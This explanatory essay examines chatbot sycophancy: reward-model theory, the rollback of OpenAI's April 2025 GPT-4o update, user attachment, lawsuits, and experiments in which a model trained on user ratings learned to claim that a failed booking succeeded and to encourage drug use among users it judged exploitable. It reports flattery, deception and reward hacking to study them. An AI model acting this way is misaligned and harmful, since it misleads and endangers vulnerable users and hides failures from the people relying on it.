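Raters may favor a reply that agrees with the user because it seems kinder or saves the user's face, even when they know the user is wrong. They may also share the user's mistake and so choose the reply they believe is true. Someone who holds a mistaken belief and enjoys hearing it confirmed has both reasons to approve. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the request also judges the replies. They did not test this, but it matters for products that train on hearts and thumbs-ups, because those always come from the person who asked.

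The evidence that raters generally prefer agreement is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how validating the preferred replies were in three datasets of human preferences. People often preferred the more validating reply in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two chatbots' replies, and in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma's team had analyzed. In Community Alignment, they often preferred the less validating one. The preference also depended on what the user had claimed and whether it was true.

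The same paper suggests how flattery could arise even when raters are unbiased. Much of what users say is correct, so raters often have good reason to prefer a reply that agrees. A reward model trained on those choices may learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong. The theorems don't cover this possibility because they assume unlimited data and a reward model that can fit each request separately.

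A chatbot may become sycophantic without human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a chatbot can learn sycophancy from another model that helped generate its training data, even when the data is neutral. The researchers asked the chatbot 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, challenged its answers in 11 ways and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer.

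Researchers explain the bias in two ways, which have different implications for superstimuli but could both be true of the same chatbot. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies sycophancy as reward hacking, while Shapira and colleagues regard it as a feature of people's preferences that the reward model has learned accurately. If they are right, the extra agreement should please the people whose choices trained the reward model. If the reward model has only learned a shortcut, the agreement may please nobody, as with the emojis that made Meta's characters tiresome.

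### What the experiments found

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions from a sycophancy test that Sharma's team had built. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user disputes the chatbot's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote 64 replies after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128.

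On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The share was slightly larger when the user disputed an answer than when the user only suggested one. It was similar for all three reward models, even though the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. On the remaining 60% to 70% of prompts, correcting replies scored higher, so the reward models encouraged accuracy.

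The researchers next tested whether the score gap predicts the effect of optimization. They took a different chatbot, generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more candidates made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely to agree on the other prompts, as the theory predicts. The same chatbot was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers used existing models and did not control how they were trained.

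There are reasons to be cautious about the 30% to 40% figure. The instruction to support the user may also have produced a warmer or more confident tone, and a reward model that scores that tone highly would seem to reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also poor tests of truthfulness. In one, the user asks for the chatbot's favorite color and suggests blue, where agreeing does no harm. Companies also often train on larger, private reward models, which may behave differently.

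### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief:

corrected score = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

A(x, y) is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false. The smallest λ that stops training from increasing agreement is (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that number is negative. In the muscle example λ is 0.5, which lowers the agreeing replies to the same score as the corrections and keeps agreement at 30%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this penalty changes the trained chatbot least, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. It doesn't change the relative probabilities within each group of replies, so the chatbot keeps whatever else it learned about writing a good correction.

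Even with the penalty, the chatbot in the same example agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, because the penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not reduce what was already there. The penalty also requires someone to know during training which users are wrong, which is feasible for trivia but not for a user's account of a quarrel with a sister.

A penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a chatbot can support a belief without saying the user is right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes models that build arguments around what the user thinks and leave out the evidence against it. If the detector misses such replies, training will make the chatbot produce more of them.

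The argument for this penalty is theoretical, since Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with it. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and used the result to choose the best of several replies, which reduced sycophancy. Nobody has yet shown that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of a chatbot's usefulness than a cruder one.

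### Whether real users reward it

Test questions about muscle and fat have right answers and low stakes. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations in which agreement could do more damage. Sharma, the lead author of the 2023 paper on sycophancy, also led this study. The team used Claude to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values.

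| Kind of potential | Typical severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a plot against the user | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments over to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions and actions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

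Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. These estimates are approximate. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this still allows a lot of disagreement.

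Reality distortion most often came through sycophantic validation, which was much more common than outright invention. Users brought a suspicion or a grand idea, Claude confirmed it with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built on the confirmation. Most groups of such conversations escalated. Longer conversations give a chatbot that tends to agree more chances to do harm. If each reply in the muscle example were independent, a chatbot that agrees 30% of the time would agree five times in a row in about 0.2% of conversations. At 54% this rises to about 5%, and at 90% to nearly 60%. Real replies aren't independent, because each one becomes part of the next request, and that may make long runs of agreement even more likely.

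The team then examined a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three kinds. *Who's in Charge?* shows these higher rates in a chart but doesn't give the numbers.

Part of the difference may come from timing. Positive ratings rose from about 73% in December 2024 to nearly 84% in October 2025, and flagged conversations also became more common during 2025. Flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when all ratings were higher, but the study compares them with the average for the whole period, 79.8%. Timing alone could explain a gap of at most about four percentage points, because no month's average exceeded the overall average by more than that.

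### Who gives a rating, and what it means

Only a minority of users rate anything, and they choose when to do it. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering reply, and half of them like it. If 2% of the pleased users and 0.5% of the displeased ones rate it, the company gets ten thumbs-ups and two or three thumbs-downs. About 80% of the ratings are positive, although half of the users disliked the reply.

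This kind of selection inflates the ratings of flagged conversations relative to others only if it affects them differently, which it might. A programmer whose code fails has an obvious reason to press thumbs-down, while someone put off by a chatbot's flattery may just close the window. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so a simple difference between coding and personal conversations probably doesn't explain it. But differences within a subject could still matter, and the data can't show how the same people would have rated a reply that challenged them.

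Sincere approval isn't necessarily a mistake. Users in these conversations often asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" or requests for a message they could send. *Who's in Charge?* notes that the ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer, and that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. Adults sometimes choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. Someone who finds it hard to write to an estranged brother may decide, after some thought, that a chatbot's draft is better than silence. That person's thumbs-up means something different from one given by a user who has just enjoyed being told that everyone else is wrong, but the two look identical in the training data.

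Users' later reactions help a little to separate the two cases. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had adopted Claude's value judgments or had acted on its advice against their own values. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later said things like "it wasn't me". The lower ratings are not very surprising, because the classifier often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. But users who had come to believe something false and seemed to act on it still gave above-average ratings. This result is more troubling for companies that train on approval, because people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

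Companies don't have to train directly on these ratings, however. The same team tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 requests designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to choose among the answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so the reward model neither favored nor discouraged them much. In Shapira and colleagues' terms, the covariance was close to zero. The requests were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that a company's choice of raters and instructions can remove much of the incentive to flatter that raw thumbs-ups would create.

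Chatbots have not become steadily more flattering as companies have trained them on more feedback. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate how flattering and how agreeable chatbots were while helping people think through decisions. On average over 30 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were sycophantic on both measures, but a comparison across models showed no substantial increase in sycophancy over time.

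## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it praised and agreed with users to an absurd degree. The company published two accounts of what had gone wrong, and journalists later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. These sources show in unusual detail how a chatbot that pleased its test users got past a company's review.

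### Release and rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, as a stopgap, they edited its system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

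Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, part of a New York Times investigation, report that a user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions a more serious example, an experiment in which the chatbot applauded acute psychotic episodes. OpenAI wrote that the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

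Some users had noticed a problem before the weekend. On Friday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". According to The Verge (2025), someone replied less than ten minutes later that the chatbot had been feeling "very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed that "it glazes too much" ("glazes" is slang for "flatters"). The word "lately" is a small clue that the flattery had started before this update.

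### The stated cause

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, it said that it trains ChatGPT with a mix of reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules and liked by users. The April update added a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also included changes involving fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

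OpenAI tests many such adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. The formula for a tilted policy, from the previous section, shows how separate tests can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a model's replies are flattering before reinforcement learning, and that the reward scores them 0.25 points below plain ones. With an optimization pressure of β = 6, training cuts flattery to about 9%. Now suppose three changes each raise the score of flattering replies by 0.1 points relative to plain ones. With only one change, training still cuts flattery to about 15%, which is half the original level and easy to overlook. With all three, flattering replies score slightly higher than plain ones, and their share rises to about 37%.

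OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Neither account describes an experiment in which engineers removed one change at a time to see whether the flattery stopped. The evidence about memory is especially thin. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The Decoder dropped this qualification and wrote that memory had made the effect even stronger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, writing six months later, describe the main cause more firmly. They report that teams that examined the update found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

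The new reward may explain the jump in flattery in April, but it can't explain all of GPT-4o's flattery. After the complaints began, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. These included the March version that OpenAI later restored. Users' choices had also shaped GPT-4o long before April. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI trained the model on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. People involved in the training said staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

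According to the Journal, early versions trained heavily this way had improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers therefore kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The thumbs-up reward was thus added to a model already trained on approval. Simon Willison, in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used thumbs data this way before, since it had been collecting the data for a couple of years.

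The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (May 2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt used with the update. It reportedly included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, some of the behavior came from an instruction to imitate each user rather than from training. OpenAI's weekend edit to the prompt, intended to reduce much of the harm before the old model was back, is consistent with this. But a prompt can also suppress a habit that came from training, so the edit doesn't show how much each contributed.

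### Why the review missed it

OpenAI checked its updates in four ways. Automated tests measured abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat. Safety tests mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users, but also covered its answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Expert testers talked to the model and judged how it felt to use. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one.

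The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

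Accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers warned the company. OpenAI wrote that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version, which staff called HH, too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The accounts could both be partly true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal test result. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model because its numbers were good.

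The most persuasive numbers came from the A/B test, which had the same flaw as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, then judged it partly by how many it earned. If users reward flattery, training on their reactions produces more of it, and the increase shows up in the test as an improvement. The test also counted users' choices between two replies and how much they used the model, but neither measures whether a user's idea deserved the praise. To catch the problem, OpenAI would have needed a measure on which flattery scores badly, such as a comparison with the facts or a judgment from someone who was not being flattered.

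Four employees said users who tried HH were also more likely to come back daily. At Chai, the reward that increased conversation length the most did less for retention, but HH increased both approval and return visits. This suggests that HH affected wanting as well as liking. It isn't strong evidence that flattery was responsible, because OpenAI has not published the size of the increase and the update also changed other things. Some people may have come back because the memory or answers were better.

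Even a well-designed A/B test can miss rare harms if it reports only averages. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 10,000 people would contain about seven such users, and their experience would barely change the average, whatever the chatbot said to them.

The public may have turned so quickly against a model that test users had liked because the test counted everyone's reactions, while public complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the company's "most vocal users". ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, so if only one in a thousand had complained, there would have been 500,000 complaints. Another possible reason is that the test showed each person only their own conversations, while people on social media could also see the chatbot praising other people's silly ideas, which makes its praise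 for one's own harder to believe. OpenAI offered a third possibility, that it had failed to account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### What OpenAI changed

The two accounts contain about a dozen promises, some of which overlap. The outcomes below come mainly from Hill and Valentino-DeVries and from OpenAI's (2026) announcement of GPT-4o's retirement.

| Promise | What followed |
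|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI sped up work on these tests, and its next default model, GPT-5, was less validating |
| Offer several default personalities | Users could choose styles such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" by November 2025, and OpenAI later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm |
| Block launches over problems of behavior, even when the numbers look good | Outsiders can't readily check, because a launch that never happens leaves little public trace |
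| Let volunteers try some updates early | The retirement announcement does not mention it |
| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | OpenAI has not shown how it weights this, and it set a target for daily use in October 2025 |

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange" to all staff. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley said the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal, set in a memo linked to the announcement, was to raise the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily return was also one of the measures on which HH had won, though a company can pursue that goal without flattering anyone, and OpenAI argues that return visits show ChatGPT is useful.

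### The version that stayed

The rollback removed HH but left the sycophancy that Altman had complained about. OpenAI restored the March version, which staff called GG, because going further back would have lost that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August 7.

HH was in use for less than a week, so most of the harm people now associate with GPT-4o can't have come from it. In March, before its release, Altman and other leaders were receiving strange emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them "as no person ever had". Reporters at The New York Times found almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to the chatbot. Three of these people died, and nine went to hospital. The chatbot had told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had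 invented a formula that would break the internet.

These cases show that ChatGPT supported delusions, but not how often it caused them. Some people may have already been unwell when they came to it, and journalists hear about the worst outcomes. Altman wrote that serious problems affect "a very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. The two statements describe different groups, since many more people are prone to delusions than have a crisis.

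### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from the menu. During the launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Some users were distraught. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who called the old model "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. In October, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Altman promised a new version with a personality closer to "what people liked about 4o".

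In September, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to other models, even when users had selected the restored GPT-4o, according to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. This added to the grievances of users who had gathered online under #keep4o. They swamped a livestreamed question session with Altman, wrote open letters and signed petitions, as Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* describes. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Business customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

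Attachment was only part of the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of a relationship with the model, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Other people complained that GPT-5 was less creative, that they had built their work around GPT-4o, or that OpenAI had taken away their choice. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and also found that the discussion covered much more than access to the model. Both samples include only people who cared enough to post, so they can't be used to estimate how common attachment was among ordinary users.

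OpenAI's figures suggest that the group was small. In January 2026 only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Sources multiplied this by more than 800 million weekly users to get about 800,000 people, a rough estimate because it applies a daily share to a weekly total. The 0.1% is also a poor measure of how many people liked the model, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying users, who had to select it instead of the default. If, for example, 5% of users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

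Attachment also makes a model harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which the researcher considers a safety problem in itself. The #keep4o campaign fits the warning, at least in part, since it helped persuade OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available for another six months. But customers also campaign for discontinued products that never manipulated them, and many of the campaign's supporters gave practical reasons unrelated to emotion.

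### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT on August 26, 2025. They allege that the chatbot systematically isolated their son from the people close to him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but this acknowledgment did not address what caused his death.

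Another suit, over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, followed in December 2025. The complaint names GPT-4o and alleges that the man responsible, already mentally unstable, met ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", after OpenAI had introduced the model (Fortune, December 2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the allegations, which include that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The motion to join the cases discussed eight of them, including five that involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cautions that such a motion is a partisan document.

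By December 1, 2026, there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families call it a defective product whose designers put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability.

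The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, but they also cite the sycophancy of some of its models. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states present the sycophancy and the chatbot's imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

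That allegation goes further than the public record. OpenAI's accounts and the Times investigation show that the company rewarded approval, tracked return visits and overruled a warning, but not that it wanted users to become dependent. The order that joined the twelve cases was procedural and didn't decide whether ChatGPT had caused harm. The same is true of a federal judge's refusal in April 2026 to pause a suit over the two deaths in Connecticut, which Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

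Not all the suits are about GPT-4o, either. The family in the Focal News report lost their 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, in April 2026. The conversations about suicide that they describe began in late March, after GPT-4o had been retired from ChatGPT. If their allegations are true, the problem continued after that model was gone.

### Are later models less sycophantic?

In October 2025, Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 handled mental health crises better than GPT-4o. GPT-5 gave advice suited to a particular condition, but it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had already admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

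Broader tests show no steady improvement across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no substantial rise in sycophancy over time and no significant fall since 2024. For that paper, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning, and every model gave more arguments for that leaning than against it. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. The rise was statistically reliable but small, and concentrated in certain categories and versions of the model.

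The newest of these tests, *FIGS* (2026), covers eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. By default, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but coldness rose. In conversations designed to detect coldness, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. People who missed GPT-4o had called its successors "cold" and "robotic". They may have been describing a real side effect of reducing flattery, and not only missing the flattery itself.

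Companies don't seem to face strong demand for more flattery than they already supply. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people discuss decisions with either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and prompted some of the chatbots to be extra sycophantic. Participants found the extra-sycophantic versions slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. They preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by larger margins. But they were discussing set tasks, such as investments and donations, with a chatbot they had just started using, so few of them had probably become attached to it.

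### Rejection and mourning

Users rejected the April update within days, which suggests that people dislike heavy flattery. But some users mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI later withdrew the model itself, so people can apparently also become deeply attached to a chatbot that flatters them.

Much of the conflict comes from treating different versions of GPT-4o as one. Users rejected HH, the most extreme version, and nobody had time to build a long relationship with it. The people who mourned GPT-4o had mostly used milder versions over many months. Both reactions make sense if people find stronger praise more attractive up to a point and irritating beyond it. Herring gulls' preference for lighter eggs had a similar limit. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly disliked extra sycophancy, which also fits.

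The two reactions may also have come from different people. The April complaints came from vocal users, many of whom were probably testing the model or sharing its worst replies, while the later grief came from people who confided in it. No published study has followed the same users through both events. The average user preferred HH in the A/B test, which is a reason to doubt that the April critics represented all users.

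The mourning shows that some people strongly wanted GPT-4o back, even though a more capable model was available. One wrote on X, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that other models say "I love you" but "only GPT‑4o made me feel it". The mourning doesn't show that the attachment came from exaggerated praise, since people also grieve for things that helped them. The emails of March 2025 are closer to evidence of a superstimulus, because the senders said that ChatGPT understood them better than any person had. But those users were self-selected, and they were comparing ChatGPT with whatever company they remembered having.

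An experiment could test this directly, but researchers outside OpenAI can no longer run it on the model that people mourned. Four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI also ended developers' access to the latest version of the model. The most recent snapshot they can still use dates from November 2024, Wu notes, before the updates that Altman called too sycophantic.

Some of what people missed was also specific to them. After the switch to GPT-5, users complained that it had lost their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. A better default personality would not have restored these. OpenAI had concluded in its first account of the April update that "a single default can't capture every preference", and it later offered a choice of styles and a control for warmth. Users who missed GPT-4o's manner could then ask for something like it without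 OpenAI making it the default for everyone.

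## How one model learns to treat users differently

GPT-4o could share a private language with one user and not with another, although both used the same model. A chatbot normally uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for everyone. It computes each reply from those weights and the text it receives, which can include the user's history as well as the latest question. Training on everyone's ratings can therefore produce a model that flatters one person and is frank with another.

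### Routes to a fitted reply

The simplest way for a model to treat users differently is to respond to what they reveal in the current conversation, and every chatbot does this. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Peters and Matz that language models could infer personality traits from 15-turn conversations. A single message can also affect how a model responds. In tests of 14 models for *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that signaled little openness to disagreement and 14% of those that signaled a lot.

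Stored memory carries information from one conversation to another. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which one component extracts short notes from a conversation, a second retrieves relevant notes later, and a third inserts them into the model's input. ChatGPT has a memory feature of this kind. Jain and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini can also draw on a user's search history, and that the Meta AI app can draw on a user's Facebook and Instagram activity.

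Users can also personalize a model themselves, by choosing one of ChatGPT's styles or creating a character on Instagram. The choice then becomes part of the model's input in every later conversation.

Products already use conversation, memory and chosen personas to adapt to users, but reward models conditioned on the user are still mainly a research topic. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that most training pipelines learn one shared reward model, which averages conflicting preferences and so favors the majority. A personalized reward model also takes in a few of the user's past choices, so it can score the same reply high for one person and low for another.

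A company could use those scores to train a separate chatbot for each user, which would be expensive, or a small add-on for each. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) also describes a cheaper option, in which a shared chatbot writes several replies and the personalized reward model picks one. This is Chai's method with a different reward model for each user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training one chatbot to act on a numerical code that summarizes a user's choices. It is uncertain how well any of these reward models capture an individual's preferences, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls measuring this an open challenge.

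### Training on simulated thumbs

A model trained on one feedback signal shared by all its users can still learn to treat particular users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment, which started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training.

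In each round of training, the model talked to 160 simulated users for each type of problem. A second language model took the user's perspective and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The ten conversations with the best ratings counted as thumbs-ups and the ten with the worst as thumbs-downs. Training made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising. The researchers did this in four settings:

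| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a harmful wish, such as to gamble or take drugs | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Seeming to succeed, when the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see the error | Claim that the booking had gone through, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on actions | Persuading the user to try something harmful, which then went well | Leave out the risks |
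| Political questions | Sharing the user's views | Agree with even extreme positions |

The original model had behaved well in almost all these conversations, though it behaved badly in some about actions and tended to agree with users on politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

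In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful reply. That is unrealistic, especially in therapy conversations, since many people who ask for help with a gambling habit would resent being told to keep gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Exploitable users (the paper calls them "gameable") gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior, and the others rewarded sound advice. The model also received a short description of each user, like the notes a memory system might keep. These descriptions suggested that exploitable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

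Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behavior, while behaving well with everyone else.

In one example, a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine asked a version of the model trained with 10% exploitable users whether a little would help him get through the working week. When his description said he relied too much on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him he needed the drug to keep his job. The researchers then changed only his character traits, making him open to other ways of managing stress, and the model warned him about relapse and offered to help him find an alternative.

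### Why so small a minority is enough

Majority opinion doesn't protect the minority here, because the model can learn a different reply for each kind of input. Let q be the probability that a user is exploitable, given everything in the input. The average score of a reply is then

average score = q · (score from exploitable users) + (1 − q) · (score from other users)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement scores 1 with exploitable users and 0 with others, while sound advice scores 0.3 and 0.8. Encouragement has the higher average only if q, the chance that a user is exploitable, is above about 53%. If 2% of users are exploitable and nothing in the input distinguishes them from the rest, encouragement averages 0.02 and sound advice averages 0.79, so training favors sound advice for everyone.

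To raise q, the probability that a user is exploitable, from 2% to 53%, a cue would have to be about 56 times as common among exploitable users as among the rest. The descriptions in the experiment were at least that informative, because the researchers had described one group as dependent and the other as independent. For users described as dependent, q was close to 1, and encouraging them earned the best ratings.

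A chatbot is more likely to learn to treat users differently when it is trained on approval from users rather than from paid raters. It usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But it has a user's messages and stored notes, which it can learn to use to tailor its replies to that person. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be even worse if companies train a separate add-on for each user.

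### Real people don't come with labels

Language models simulated all the users in this experiment, and the researchers had stated each user's vulnerability explicitly. A real chatbot would have only weaker hints, so Williams and colleagues tested several of those.

In one test, the model could tell exploitable users from the rest only by hints about their favorite color, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with users described as gullible. Describing a user as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first, while a color hint such as a red armband doesn't. The model can therefore target people without a concept of vulnerability, as long as something in the input correlates with how they rate.

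Another test used identical opening messages and no descriptions, so the model could tell users apart only by their replies. It often misjudged them. About 75% of conversations with exploitable users turned harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with other users.

Half of the users in these follow-up tests were exploitable. By the formula above, slight evidence is enough to raise q from 50% to 53%, but raising it from 2% to 53% takes very strong evidence. The tests therefore don't show that a model could find a 2% minority from faint hints.

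### What an average hides

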